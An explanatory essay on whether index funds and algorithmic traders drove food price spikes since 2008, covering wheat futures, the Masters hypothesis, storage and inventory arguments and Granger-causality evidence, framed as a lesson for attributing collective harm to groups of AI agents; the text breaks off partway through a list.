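# Attributing harm to classes of automated agents: lessons from the debate over speculation and food prices

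## The food price spikes and the traders who were blamed

Since 2008, economists, physicists, campaigners and regulators have argued over whether financial trading makes food more expensive. Those who say it does blame two classes of traders rather than any single firm. One is funds that buy grain contracts by a published formula, and the other is traders who let software place their orders. The debate is relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that act with some independence, because many agents in one market could also together cause harm that none of them caused alone.

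### How a wheat futures contract works

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a set amount of a commodity at a set price on a later date. A wheat contract on the Chicago Board of Trade, whose wheat price is a reference for the world trade, covers 5,000 bushels. Wheat for December delivery stood at $6.28¼ a bushel on 21 October 2026, according to Morningstar's *Wheat Futures Drop as Funds Keep Shedding Long Positions* (2026), so one contract was worth about $31,400.

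A farmer with 5,000 bushels of wheat in store who plans to sell in December can fix the income now by selling one December futures contract. If wheat then drops by a dollar a bushel, the grain brings in $5,000 less, but the farmer can buy the contract back for $5,000 less than it sold for, and the two cancel out. If wheat rises by a dollar, the gain on the grain covers the loss on the contract. This is called hedging, and a miller who needs wheat in December can do it the other way, by buying a contract. *The Financialization of Food Commodity Markets* (Gilbert and Pfuderer, 2013) describes the main hedgers as firms in the middle of the supply chain, such as grain elevator operators, who buy and store farmers' crops. These firms own grain, so on balance they sell futures.

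Hedgers who want to sell do not always find hedgers who want to buy. Speculators, who have no grain to protect, take the other side of these trades and accept the price risk in the hope of a profit. A trader who has bought contracts is "long" and one who has sold them is "short".

Grain elevators base the prices they pay farmers on Chicago futures prices. Michael Masters, who ran a hedge fund, and Adam White, a research analyst, made the best-known accusation against the funds in *The Accidental Hunt Brothers* (2008). They give the example of a wheat farmer whose local elevator pays the Chicago futures price plus or minus a "basis", a local difference that normally reflects the cost of transport. With a basis of 30 cents below Chicago, the elevator pays $5.98¼ when the futures price is $6.28¼. If the basis stays the same, a 20-cent rise in Chicago raises the elevator's price by 20 cents.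 The miller then pays more for wheat, and the baker pays more for flour. Gilbert and Pfuderer suggest that some food processors do not hedge at all because they can pass higher costs on to their customers. Shoppers notice the increase more in a sack of flour than in a supermarket loaf in a rich country, because wheat makes up a much larger part of the flour's price.

### The price record

The prices of wheat, maize and rice more than doubled in 2007 and early 2008, then fell back by late 2008. Another steep rise began in the autumn of 2010 and continued into 2011.

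The usual measure of international food prices is the Food Price Index of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). It averages the international prices of five commodity groups (cereals, vegetable oils, meat, dairy and sugar), weighted by their shares of exports. The index reached a record of about 160 points in March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

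Crop prices climbed again in the summer of 2026. Wheat rose 5.8% in July, according to Xinhua's *Global food prices edge up in July amid heatwaves, regional conflicts* (2026), and a further 2.6% in August, according to the FAO. In September it rose another 6.3% to its highest level since August 2023, which the FAO attributed to transport problems in the Black Sea and dry weather in North America. The December wheat contract in Chicago peaked at $7.95 a bushel, according to Blohm's *What will it take to help wheat futures rally in 2027?* (2026), but had fallen by about a fifth by 21 October. The FAO's overall food price index moved much less than wheat did, partly because meat became cheaper. It rose from 131.1 points in July to 136.0 in September, then fell to 132.0 in November. The November figure was 5.4% higher than a year earlier and 17.6% below the 2022 peak, the latter according to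 Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Food Prices Extend Monthly Fall in November* (2026).

High prices for staple foods benefit farmers with grain to sell, but hurt people who buy most of their food and have little money left afterward. Aulerich, Irwin and Garcia (2013), in *Bubbles, Food Prices, and Speculation*, quote Robert Zoellick, then president of the World Bank, who said in February 2011 that rising prices were pushing millions into poverty and bearing hardest on those who spend more than half their income on food. Brobakk and Almås, in *Increasing Food and Energy Prices in 2008*, connect the earlier rise with hunger, unrest and political protest, and cite an FAO figure from the time that 1 billion people were getting less food than they needed. In 2026 the FAO's chief economist, Maximo Torero, expected consumers in countries that import their food and energy to feel the pressure first.

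### Index traders and algorithmic traders

An index trader is a fund, or a bank hedging for one, that buys a fixed basket of commodity futures and replaces expiring contracts with later ones according to published rules. In 2008 about 95% of the money invested this way followed one of two indexes, the S&P-GSCI, with 24 commodities, or the Dow Jones-AIG, with 19. The investor was typically a pension fund, which seldom traded futures itself. Masters and White cite reports that 85% to 90% of these investors used a swap, in which the pension fund pays a bank the Treasury bill rate plus a fee, the bank pays the pension fund the index's return, and the bank buys futures to cover that payment.

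Futures expire, so whoever holds them to track the index must "roll" them, selling the contract that is about to expire and buying a later one. The index rules also set the timing, with a fifth of the position rolled on each of five consecutive business days, which leaves the holder nothing to decide. If a pension fund puts $500 million into the S&P-GSCI at the weights of July 2008, 3% of it, or $15 million, goes into Chicago wheat, whatever the harvest looks like. At $6 a bushel that buys 500 contracts, and at $10 it buys 300. Masters and White call this demand insensitive to price, which is true of the dollars invested, though that money buys fewer bushels when wheat is expensive.

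An algorithmic trader uses software to choose and send its orders. The software receives prices and other traders' orders as they arrive, and each time calculates whether to buy, sell or withdraw. High-frequency traders are the fastest kind and may hold a position for less than a second. Trading by rule is older than algorithmic trading. Gilbert and Pfuderer note that many of the speculative funds that have long worked in commodity futures were trend followers, which bought or sold according to a procedure for spotting trends in past prices. Once grain trading had moved from the pit to electronic screens, a program could both apply the rule and place the orders.

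Critics accuse index traders and algorithmic traders of different harms. Index traders buy and then hold for years, so critics blame them for the level of prices over months or longer. Many algorithmic traders, especially the fastest, buy and sell within the day and end it holding little. Critics blame them for sudden price swings and for withdrawing offers just when others need to trade. Evidence against one class is therefore not evidence against the other. A single order can involve both, since a bank may use a program to buy its index position, but the program determines only when to buy, because the index formula has already determined what to buy.

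Neither class consists of AI agents in the present sense. An index trader is automated only in that a rule determines its trades in advance, and clerks with telephones could carry them out. But index traders resemble a population of AI agents in that their behaviour has a common source. They trade alike because they follow the same written rules, and agents built on the same model may also act alike. The trading was also concentrated, with four banks reportedly controlling 70% of the index swap positions in 2008. However, the rules are public, so an outsider can work out next month's trades from them.

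An algorithmic trader is more like an AI agent. It reacts to events, including what other programs do, and its owner keeps the code secret. But the owner built it for a narrow task and can often rerun the code on the same data to see what it would have done. An AI agent built on a language model can read the news, choose a method and change it halfway, and a second run may go differently from the first. This is one reason researchers put groups of these agents into a shared market and observe them.

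### The Masters hypothesis

Masters (2008) presented the case against index traders to a US Senate committee on 20 May 2008, testifying that the money in index strategies had grown from $13 billion at the end of 2003 to $260 billion in March 2008. Ten weeks later, Masters and White put the total at $317 billion and calculated that the prices of the 25 commodities in the indexes had risen by an average of just over 200% in five years.

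"The Accidental Hunt Brothers" takes its title from the brothers who tried to corner the silver market. The Hunts drove silver from under $10 an ounce to over $50, and it fell back within three months once the exchange made them sell. The pension funds of 2008 were not trying to corner a market. According to the paper, each investor was "trying to do the right thing" for its own portfolio and did not know what they were all doing together.

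Economists came to call the claim the Masters hypothesis. Aulerich and colleagues define it as the claim that unprecedented buying by index investors created a massive bubble in futures prices, and describe how the bubble was supposed to pass into the price of the physical goods. Masters and White's own wording varies. In one passage they hold index traders "at least partially responsible" for the tripling of prices, and in another they write that the money has driven prices far beyond what supply and demand would indicate. Which version a study tests matters, because a test can rule out a massive bubble without ruling out a rise of a few per cent.

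The evidence in the 2008 report was mostly about size and timing. Index investors put about $25 billion into commodity futures during 2004, equal to 14% of a market then worth $183 billion. Index holdings and prices rose together over the following years. The prices of all 25 commodities rose, whereas the report argues that ordinary supply and demand would have pushed some up and others down.

Part of that joint rise follows from how index holdings are valued. A holding's value is the number of contracts multiplied by their price, so it grows with the price even if nobody invests more money. Masters and White acknowledge this and estimate the new money from 2004 to mid-2008 at $173 billion. The rest of the increase, roughly $130 billion, came from gains on money already in the market. Prices also did not rise most where index traders were most prominent. The table compares two series from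 the report for seven of the markets. The first is the average share of long positions that index traders held in the first half of 2008.

| Market | Index traders' share of long positions, 2008 | Price change, July 2003 to July 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean hogs | 67.3% | +11% |
| Wheat (Chicago) | 65.9% | +177% |
| Live cattle | 61.0% | +48% |
| Soybeans | 43.3% | +160% |
| Cotton | 41.1% | +18% |
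| Corn | 36.8% | +214% |
| Crude oil (US benchmark) | 28.8% | +364% |

Index traders held two-thirds of the long positions in hogs, whose price barely rose, and under a third in crude oil, whose price more than quadrupled. They may still have pushed prices up, since hog prices might have fallen without them and a share of positions is only a rough measure of buying pressure. But a rise in both total index investment and overall commodity prices is not enough to show that index traders caused the price increase.

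Several international organisations nevertheless supported the claim, and a Senate subcommittee concluded in 2009 that index investment in wheat amounted to "excessive speculation".

### Harm by a class as a counterfactual

What Masters and White alleged is a class-level attribution. To establish one is to show that a harm would have been smaller had a whole class of agents been absent or behaved differently, whether or not any member is individually to blame. For a price it comes down to a subtraction:

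effect of the class = price with the class − price without it

The effect of index traders on the price of wheat is the difference between the actual price and what the price would have been on the same day, with the same weather and wars, if they had not been in the market. Suppose, purely for illustration, that index traders accounted for 40 cents of the $7.95 a bushel at which wheat peaked in 2026. Without them the price would have been $7.55, so a miller buying 5,000 bushels paid $2,000 too much. Only the $7.95 is on record. The other price has to be estimated, and most of the research since 2008 tries different ways of estimating it. The effect can also be zero, or negative if the traders keep prices down.

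"Without the class" also needs defining, because other speculators might replace the traders who are removed. Masters and White proposed more than one remedy, and each implies a different comparison. One was to ban index strategies. Another was to hold all index traders jointly to one trader's position limit (the legal cap on how many contracts a trader may hold), on the ground that they all follow the same published method. They estimated that this would have cut index holdings from $317 billion to about $8 billion.

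The effect of a class can differ from the sum of its members' effects. For example, 100 funds might each buy 100 wheat contracts in a market where the first 5,000 contracts don't move the price and every further 100 raise it by one cent. Together the funds would raise the price by 50 cents. Removing any one of them would lower it by only one cent, which nobody would notice when wheat can fall by about 15 cents in a day, as it did on 21 October 2026. Examining the funds one at a time would therefore show almost no effect from each, and adding up those effects would give a dollar, twice the actual increase.

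Attributing harm to a class of traders also differs from proving manipulation, which means showing that a particular trader set out to distort the price. Masters and White insist that US law treats excessive speculation and manipulation as separate problems with separate remedies, and they complain that the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had come to look only for manipulation. An investigator who finds no manipulator still has to ask whether the class as a whole affected prices, since it could do so without any one trader intending to.

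Trading records alone cannot show what the price would have been without the speculators' trades. Morningstar reported that on the day of that 15-cent fall, traders were closing long positions on signs of an attempt to restart talks on ending the Russian-Ukrainian war. Their selling may have pushed wheat lower than the news warranted, or it may simply have been how the news got into the price. The same sales would appear in the records either way.

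## Theory: how a class of traders could move food prices, and why it might not

Economists who reject the Masters hypothesis argue partly from theory. Index traders never own any wheat, and these economists doubt that anyone can keep its price high for long without buying grain and holding it off the market. Their opponents respond by describing several ways futures trading could affect what a miller pays.

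### The case against an effect

Every futures contract has a buyer and a seller, so Irwin, Sanders and Merrin (2009) argue in *Devil or Angel?* that calling the money index investors put into futures new demand makes no more sense than calling the matching sales new supply. Contracts also can't run out. If a fund wants 500 wheat contracts and other traders will sell 500 at $6, the exchange records 500 new contracts and the price stays at $6. On this view, the price moves only when traders learn something that changes their estimates of supply or demand.

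Index traders also avoid delivery. A fund rolls its contracts before they expire, so it never takes any of the physical commodity off the market. The Hunt brothers, to whom Masters and White compared the pension funds, spent tens of millions of dollars on physical silver as well as buying futures. Irwin and colleagues found no evidence that index funds owned stocks of any commodity. Irwin and colleagues accept that futures prices lead cash prices over minutes or days, because futures are quicker and cheaper to trade, but argue that over longer periods the price depends on the people who buy and sell the physical goods.

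The fact that every futures trade has a buyer and a seller does not rule out speculators raising prices. Every house sale has a buyer and a seller too, and house prices still rise when more people want to buy. The argument about delivery is stronger, because it links the futures price to the amount of grain in store.

### The storage relation

Someone who needs wheat in three months can buy a futures contract now, or buy wheat now and store it. If one way were much cheaper, traders would switch to it until the difference disappeared. Knittel and Pindyck (2013), in *The Simple Economics of Commodity Price Speculation*, apply this reasoning to crude oil, but it holds for any commodity that people can store:

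futures price = spot price + interest + storage cost − convenience yield

The spot price is the price for immediate delivery. Interest is what the money tied up in the grain could have earned elsewhere. The convenience yield is the benefit of having stock on hand. For example, a mill with wheat in its silo can keep running when a train is late. This benefit shrinks as stocks grow.

In an invented example, the spot price of wheat is $6.00, three months' interest is 6 cents, storage costs 15 cents, and the convenience yield is 30 cents because stocks are low. The three-month futures price is then $6.00 + $0.06 + $0.15 − $0.30 = $5.91.

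Now suppose index traders push the futures price up to $6.11, though nothing about the harvest has changed. Storing wheat and selling it forward, which used to break even, now earns an elevator 20 cents a bushel, or $1,000 a contract. Elevators buy wheat to store, which raises the spot price. At the higher price, users buy less and suppliers offer more, so stocks grow, which lowers the convenience yield.

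| Stage | Futures price | Convenience yield | Spot price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the index traders buy | $5.91 | 30¢ | $6.00 |
| Futures rise, stocks still low | $6.11 | 30¢ | $6.20 |
| Stocks growing | $6.11 | 20¢ | $6.10 |
| Stocks high and no longer growing | $6.11 | 10¢ | $6.00 |
| Index traders leave, stocks still high | $5.91 | 10¢ | $5.80 |

The spot price stays above $6.00 only while stocks are growing. Once they stop growing, it returns to $6.00, even though the futures price is still high. When the index traders leave, elevators sell their extra grain, and wheat is cheaper than normal until the extra is gone. Index traders could therefore raise the price of wheat for a time, but it would stay high for years only if stocks kept growing for years.

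### The inventory test

This gives researchers a test. If speculation raised the price of a commodity, stocks of it should have grown. Knittel and Pindyck calculate by how much, using elasticities, which give the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price rises by 1%. If supply and demand start in balance and the price rises to *m* times its old level, then

growth in stocks ÷ old consumption = *m*^(supply elasticity) − *m*^(demand elasticity)

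Oil went from about $60 a barrel in 2007 to about $130 in 2008. With a supply elasticity of 0.2 and a demand elasticity of −0.2, speculation could have produced that rise only if US stocks had grown by 168 million barrels a month, which would have doubled commercial stocks in less than two months. But commercial stocks fell by 28 million barrels during 2007 and rose by 55 million during 2008. Knittel and Pindyck conclude that speculation cannot explain the price rise unless both elasticities are close to zero.

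A bubble should also have raised grain stocks, but Irwin and colleagues report that stocks of corn, wheat and soybeans fell sharply from 2005 through 2007. Meanwhile, the price of Chicago wheat rose from $3.46 a bushel in January 2006 to $8.96 in April 2008.

The test is weaker for grain than for oil, however, because people keep eating when bread becomes more expensive and farmers cannot grow more until the next harvest. If the supply elasticity is zero and the demand elasticity is −0.1, that rise in wheat to 2.6 times its old price would require stocks to grow over a year by 9% of consumption, or about a month's supply. With a demand elasticity of −0.02, stocks would need to grow by only 2%, or about a week's supply.

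An increase in stocks of a week's supply could easily go unnoticed, because much of the world's grain is on farms or in government reserves, where outsiders can only estimate it. A farmer who expects higher prices may keep grain in the bin, which holds the spot price up without adding to the stocks that elevators report. Governments also change their reserves for reasons unrelated to the market. *Accurate market price formation model with both supply-demand and trend-following* (Lagi, Bar-Yam and colleagues, 2015) attributes part of the fall in world grain stocks around 2000 to a policy change in China.

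Timing is a further difficulty. Gilbert and Pfuderer argue that grain stocks respond too slowly to stop a bubble that lasts weeks or months. Lagi and colleagues expect stocks to respond after six to twelve months, and note that world grain stocks grew fastest between September 2008 and September 2009, about a year after the first price spike. But a worldwide recession had reduced demand by then, which could also have increased stocks.

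Even accurate and timely figures would not be enough, because the test requires comparing stocks with what they would have been without the speculators. Knittel and Pindyck acknowledge that stocks can fall during a speculative episode if they would otherwise have fallen further. The decline in stocks from 2005 to 2007 is therefore good evidence against a very large bubble lasting several years, but much weaker evidence against a 10% price rise lasting one season.

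### Too few sellers

Aulerich and colleagues reject the Masters hypothesis, but they list three conditions under which index buying could move prices away from what supply and demand would justify. One is a lack of liquidity, meaning that traders cannot buy or sell large amounts quickly without moving the price. For example, if sellers offer 200 wheat contracts at $6.00, 200 at $6.01 and 200 at $6.02, a fund that buys 500 at once takes all the contracts below $6.02, and the next buyer has to pay that price. Gilbert and Pfuderer expect such effects to fade fairly quickly, unless other traders wrongly assume that the rise reflects new information.

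Index traders place some of their largest orders when they roll. This should push the price of the expiring contract down and the price of the later one up, widening the spread between the two prices. Irwin and colleagues quote a newspaper report of a roll by an oil fund in February 2009. The fund was due to move 80,000 contracts from March to April at the end of a trading day, and because it had published the date, other traders apparently traded ahead of it. The spread widened from $4 to $5.98 in the last half hour, and the roll cost the fund about $120 million more than it would have a day earlier.

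Irwin and colleagues use the case to argue that well-funded speculators would correct any predictable mispricing caused by index funds by trading to profit from it. But here the speculators moved the spread against the fund. The case shows that a large rule-following trader can affect relative prices for an afternoon, but not that it can raise the price of a commodity for a year.

### Arbitrage that is too risky

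A trader who thinks wheat is too expensive can sell futures and wait for the price to fall, but futures exchanges settle gains and losses every day. If a hedge fund sells 100 contracts at $8 a bushel because it thinks wheat is worth $6, and the price first rises to $9, the fund has to pay $500,000 straight away. It may run out of money before the price falls.

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) models a market in which some traders, called noise traders, hold mistaken beliefs that change unpredictably. Rational traders could profit by betting against them, but hold back because the mistakes may get worse before they are corrected. The price can then stay far from the asset's real value, even when that value is certain. Noise traders also take on more of the risk they create, so they can earn more on average than rational traders, and losses need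 not drive them out of the market.

Whether index traders fit this model is disputed. Irwin and colleagues think they are too predictable to fit it, since their trading rules are public. Futures contracts also expire, and the futures price has to meet the spot price at expiry, so a seller knows when the gap between the two will close. But the rules do not show how much money investors will add or withdraw, which Irwin and colleagues recognise as the main uncertainty. In late 2007, a speculator could know the dates of the next roll but not how many billions pension funds would add by the spring.

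Grain elevators take less risk than the hedge fund because they own the grain they sell forward. They would still store more wheat when futures prices were too high, so this explanation, like the simple storage relation, implies that stocks should grow.

### Orders mistaken for information

Traders watch prices partly to find out what others know. A large purchase might come from a company that has seen a failing crop, so other traders may raise their bids in response. Irwin and colleagues trace this argument to Grossman (1986), in *An analysis of the role of "insider trading" on futures markets*. If the buyer is a pension fund spreading its risks, the other traders have reacted to news that does not exist. Irwin and colleagues doubt that traders made this mistake often, because index funds were widely publicized.

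Sockin and Xiong (2013), in *Informational Frictions and Commodity Markets*, show how such a mistake could affect the price of the physical commodity. In their model, manufacturers around the world use an input such as copper. None of them can observe how strong the world economy is, so each relies on a rough private estimate and on market prices. The futures price depends on two things:

log(futures price) = *a* × log(strength of the economy) + *b* × noise + a constant

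The noise is trading by financial investors for reasons unrelated to copper, and *a* and *b* are both positive. Manufacturers see the futures price but not the reasons for it. When financial investors buy, manufacturers interpret part of the price rise as a sign of a stronger economy, so they plan more production and order more copper. These orders raise the spot price, even though the investors close their positions before delivery.

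The inventory test assumes that users buy less when speculation makes a commodity too expensive, leaving more of it in storage. Sockin and Xiong point out that their model undermines this test, because users may buy more instead, and stocks need not grow.

The model's fit to food is less clear. It leaves out storage and concerns industrial inputs whose prices indicate the state of the world economy. A rise in the price of wheat gives a baker no reason to bake more bread. Governments, however, may take a high grain price as a sign of scarcity. Lagi and colleagues attribute the 2008 peak in rice prices to the world's reaction after India responded to rising wheat prices by stopping rice exports.

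That episode complicates one of the main comparisons used against the Masters hypothesis. Irwin and colleagues note that rice futures, which the popular indexes left out, rose 168% between January 2006 and April 2008. Edible beans, which have no futures market, rose 78%. These increases show that a food can become much more expensive without index buying in its own market. But if index traders had helped to raise the price of wheat, they would also have indirectly helped to raise the price of rice, and comparing the two would understate their effect.

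All of this can happen even when traders act sensibly. The economist Kenneth Singleton told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) that occasional booms and busts are probably inherent in markets where information and funding are limited. Stein's *Informational Externalities and Welfare-reducing Speculation* argues that additional speculators spread risk more widely but can make it harder for existing traders to learn from prices.

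### Trend following

Some speculators buy because the price has gone up. Suppose a large index order raises the price of wheat by 10 cents, and trend followers respond to each increase by buying enough to cause another increase 60% as large. The price rises by another 6 cents, then 3.6 cents, and so on, for a total rise of 25 cents. If each increase were larger than the last, the price would climb faster and faster until other traders stopped it or the trend followers ran out of money. Lagi and colleagues, who fitted a model of this kind to the FAO index, blame such speculation for the peaks of 2008 and 2011. Gilbert and Pfuderer add that even well-informed traders may find it rational to follow a trend away from the price that supply and demand would justify.

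The example also shows why responsibility is hard to divide between classes. Without the index order, the price would not have risen, so the index traders' effect is the full 25 cents. Without the trend followers, the price would have risen 10 cents, so their effect is 15 cents. The two effects add up to 40 cents, although the price rose only 25 cents.

### Cash prices copied from futures

Grain elevators pay farmers the Chicago futures price plus or minus a basis, so futures traders directly influence cash prices. Lagi and colleagues cite this practice against the claim that investors who never take delivery cannot affect grain prices. But if a rise in the Chicago price makes the local price too high, farmers will want to sell more than millers want to buy, and the elevator will fill up. It must then offer farmers less relative to Chicago or pay for more storage. The practice can therefore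 spread a price rise quickly without being able to sustain it.

### A bubble or cheaper insurance

Index buying can also raise futures prices without anyone making a mistake. Suppose everyone expects wheat to cost $6.00 at harvest. Speculators may be willing to buy futures only at $5.80, because they want an expected profit of 20 cents, called the risk premium, for taking on the farmer's risk. A pension fund that wants commodities to balance its shares and bonds might accept 10 cents and pay $5.90. The farmer then receives $500 more per contract for the same protection. A miller who hedges by buying futures pays more, but most hedgers are sellers.

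Aulerich and colleagues cite an argument that this effect is "rational and beneficial" and should be treated separately from a bubble. Position data fit this effect better in corn than in live cattle. Irwin and colleagues report that between early 2006 and early 2008, speculators' long positions in corn, including those of index traders, grew by about 234,000 contracts, while hedgers' short positions grew by about 525,000. Speculators were therefore meeting a growing need for insurance. In live cattle, speculators' long positions grew by about 68,000 contracts and hedgers' short positions by only 16,000, so other speculators had to make most of the matching sales.

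The saving to hedgers may be small. *A Tale of Two Premiums* finds that hedgers earn back most of what they pay for insurance by taking the other side when speculators want to trade quickly.

A lower risk premium could explain a lasting price rise of a few per cent, but not a rise in wheat to 2.6 times its earlier price. In the example, it could add at most 20 cents unless buyers were willing to accept an expected loss. Finding a rise of a few per cent is therefore not enough to show harm.

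### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what they lead one to expect from stocks, timing, spreads and comparisons between markets.

| Explanation | Stocks | Timing | Spreads | Across markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Follow harvests and consumption | No price response to index orders | No response to rolling | Rises unrelated to index trading |
| Too few sellers | Little change | Price jumps with the order, then falls back within days | Widen during the roll, then recover | Largest where index orders are big for the market |
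| Risky arbitrage | Grow, perhaps after a delay | Lasts while investors' flows remain large and uncertain | Futures high relative to spot | Largest where index holdings are large and hard to bet against |
| Orders mistaken for information | May stay flat or fall | Lasts until better information arrives | No clear prediction, as spot and futures both rise | Largest where other information is poor; can reach markets without index traders |
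| Trend following | Grow after a delay | Builds on earlier rises, overshoots and reverses | No clear prediction | Depends on trend followers more than on index traders |
| Cash prices copied from futures | Build up in elevators if the price is too high | Cash prices follow within a day | Basis steady at first, then cash falls relative to futures | Limited to crops priced off an exchange |
| Lower risk premium | Grow slightly | One modest rise without a crash, then lower average returns for buyers | Futures rise slightly relative to spot | Largest where hedgers had paid most for insurance |

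## Granger-causality studies: do traders' positions predict prices?

If index traders push up the price of wheat and other traders take time to react, the index traders' purchases should help to predict where the price goes next. Economists usually check this with a Granger-causality test, which shows whether adding past values of one series improves a forecast of another series based on its own past values. Most of these tests have found that index traders' positions do not help to predict crop prices. Economists disagree about how much that proves, because a purchase that moves the price at once leaves no later price change to predict.

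### How the test works

A researcher compares two forecasts of today's price change. One uses only past price changes, and the other adds past changes in traders' positions. Aulerich and colleagues write the second forecast as

*R*ₜ = α + γ₁*R*ₜ₋₁ + … + γₘ*R*ₜ₋ₘ + β₁*X*ₜ₋₁ + … + βₙ*X*ₜ₋ₙ + εₜ

*R*ₜ is the return on day *t*, the percentage change in the futures price since the day before. *X*ₜ is the change that day in index traders' net holdings, measured as long contracts minus short ones. The intercept α is the part of the return that is the same every day, and εₜ is the part the equation doesn't explain. *m* and *n* are how many past days to include. Selecting them with a formula that penalises extra terms gave one day for each in 10 of the 12 markets studied.

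The null hypothesis is that every position coefficient is zero:

β₁ = β₂ = … = βₙ = 0

If β₁ were 0.00002, a purchase of 1,000 contracts yesterday would add 0.02% to the forecast of today's return. If it were zero, yesterday's purchases would not change the forecast. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis when chance alone would produce estimates at least this far from zero less than 5% of the time.

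The equation includes past returns because index traders may buy after a price rise. If price rises also tend to continue, leaving out past returns would make these purchases seem to predict the next rise, even if the earlier rise alone predicted it just as well.

### Daily records from 12 markets

Most researchers have had only the US futures regulator's public reports on index traders, which are weekly, start in 2006 and combine all delivery months. Aulerich and colleagues used the regulator's confidential large trader data, which record each large trader's positions daily and list each delivery month separately. In corn, for example, a trader has to report any position of 250 contracts or more. The data cover 70% to 90% of open contracts. They included 42 index traders, 33 of whom traded in at least 10 of the 12 markets.

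The main tests cover January 2004 to September 2009, including 2004 and 2005, when index positions grew fastest. The paper reports 1,147 daily observations per market in the text and 1,447 in the tables. The larger figure fits the number of trading days in the period.

The table gives the results for each market. The effect is the change in the next day's return, in basis points (hundredths of a percent), after index traders buy one standard deviation more than usual. One standard deviation averages about 1,000 contracts across the markets. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this far from zero if the null hypothesis is true. The last column is for separate tests during the weeks when index traders rolled their contracts.

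| Market | Effect on next day's return | p-value | p-value during rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocoa | +3.4 | 0.512 | under 0.001 |
| Coffee | +2.1 | 0.683 | 0.857 |
| Cotton | −2.4 | 0.563 | under 0.001 |
| Sugar | −2.3 | 0.804 | 0.490 |
| Feeder cattle | −3.2 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Lean hogs | −12.7 | under 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Live cattle | −0.2 | 0.890 | 0.001 |
| Corn | −2.7 | 0.259 | 0.633 |
| Soybeans | +3.2 | 0.288 | 0.704 |
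| Soybean oil | −2.9 | 0.258 | 0.560 |
| Wheat (Chicago) | −4.2 | 0.051 | 0.088 |
| Wheat (Kansas City) | −4.2 | 0.021 | 0.001 |

Aulerich and colleagues rejected the null hypothesis in 3 of the 12 markets (feeder cattle, lean hogs and Kansas City wheat), and in all three the price tended to fall after index traders bought. The average effect across the 12 markets was about minus two basis points, or roughly $7 on a $30,000 wheat contract. A joint test of all 12 markets also rejected the null hypothesis, again with a negative effect.

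One possible reason for the negative sign is that a large order pushes the price up for a few hours and the price then falls back. Another is that traders who sell to index funds are rewarded for taking on risk by a futures price that starts slightly too high and then declines. In both cases the price would first have risen on the day of the purchase, which the equation leaves out.

Index traders' largest trades come when they roll. By 2009, only about half of their rolling took place during the five days set out in the index rules, the schedule many studies assume they follow. Aulerich and colleagues therefore used a window of about a month, which covered 90% of it. The position coefficients were negative in all 12 markets and significantly different from zero in five, whereas they should be positive if rolling lowers the price of the expiring contract and raises the price of the later one.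 In cotton, where the effect was largest, typical rolling narrowed the gap between the two prices by about 0.2%. Aulerich and colleagues suggest that other traders anticipate the roll and are ready to take the other side.

The reverse test gave clearer results. In 8 of the 12 markets, past returns helped to predict index traders' purchases, and the traders bought slightly more after prices rose. In corn, a typical daily rise led them to add about 270 contracts to holdings of several hundred thousand. Index traders were therefore slightly less indifferent to price than Masters and White described, though the banks that hedge index swaps may have caused this pattern by choosing when to buy.

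Aulerich and colleagues conclude that the Masters hypothesis is "simply not a valid characterization of reality". They accept that index buying may have put very slight upward pressure on prices.

### Monthly prices and other measures

Studies that found a link between speculation and food prices mostly used monthly data. In *When Speculation Matters*, Robles, Torero and von Braun (2009) tested whether trading in Chicago helped to predict the spot prices of wheat, corn, soybeans and rice. They used five indicators of speculation, such as the number of contracts traded and the share of positions held by traders who were not hedging. For each indicator and crop, they ran the test 49 times, starting with the 30 months from January 2002 and moving the period forward by a month each time.

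Some indicators predicted prices in some periods: the ratio of contracts traded to contracts open for wheat and rice, and speculators' share of short positions for corn and soybeans. Data on index traders' positions began only in 2006, so Robles and colleagues ran a single test for each of three crops, on about 29 months of data. They found an effect for corn but not for wheat or soybeans.

Five indicators, four crops and 49 periods make 980 tests. Even if speculation had no effect, we would expect about 49 of them to be positive at the 5% level. Neighbouring periods also share 29 of their 30 months, so a chance result in one tends to recur in the next. Robles and colleagues call the evidence "far from conclusive". Von Braun later said, with more certainty, that the debate "can be put to rest" (quoted in Irwin, 2012, *Does the Masters Hypothesis Explain Recent Food Price Spikes?*).

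A companion study, *Recent Food Prices Movements* (Cooke and Robles, 2009), added other possible causes, including oil prices, ethanol production, exchange rates and grain exports. It found evidence mainly for futures trading as an explanation and little for the others. But the monthly data, from 2002 to early 2009, contain only about 85 observations and one big price spike, so anything that rose and fell at about the same time could appear to explain the spike.

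In *How to Understand High Food Prices*, Gilbert (2010) concluded that index investment was the main channel through which monetary and other economy-wide forces raised food prices in 2007 and 2008. He combined index traders' positions in 12 agricultural markets into one measure and found that it helped predict the International Monetary Fund (IMF) food price index between March 2006 and June 2009.

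Gilbert later weakened this evidence. In *The role of index trading in price formation* (2014), he and Pfuderer repeated the test with data up to December 2011, and the link to food prices was no longer significant at the 5% level. The same agricultural positions did predict the prices of metals and crude oil. Buying wheat and cattle futures can hardly raise the price of copper, so Gilbert and Pfuderer infer that index investors were acting on information about where commodity prices in general were heading. If that explains the result for oil, it may also explain the link to food prices.

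Capelle-Blancard and Coulibaly (2011), in *Index Trading and Agricultural Commodity Prices*, tested 12 agricultural futures markets together so their estimates accounted for news affecting several markets at once. They also simulated how large a result chance could produce in each market, instead of relying on a standard table. They concluded that index positions did not cause futures prices. Gilbert and Pfuderer note two exceptions, live cattle before September 2008 and cocoa after it. Across 12 markets and two periods, chance would produce about one or two exceptions.

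| Study | Prices | Index positions | Period | Where positions predicted prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aulerich and colleagues | Daily futures prices in 12 markets | Daily change in contracts held | 2004–2009 | 3 markets, with a negative effect in each |
| Capelle-Blancard and Coulibaly | Futures prices in 12 markets | Weekly public reports | 2006–2010 | Live cattle before September 2008, cocoa after it |
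| Robles and colleagues | Monthly spot prices of 3 crops | Contracts held | 2006–2008 | Corn |
| Gilbert | Monthly IMF food price index | Combined holdings in 12 markets | 2006–2009 | The food index as a whole |

All four samples end before 2012, so they do not cover the price rises of 2022 and 2026.

### Three ways to read a result

Grosche (2014), in *What Does Granger Causality Prove?*, found that economists interpret the same test in three ways:

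- **As evidence of cause.** A cause comes before its effect, so if index buying regularly comes before price rises, it may be causing them.
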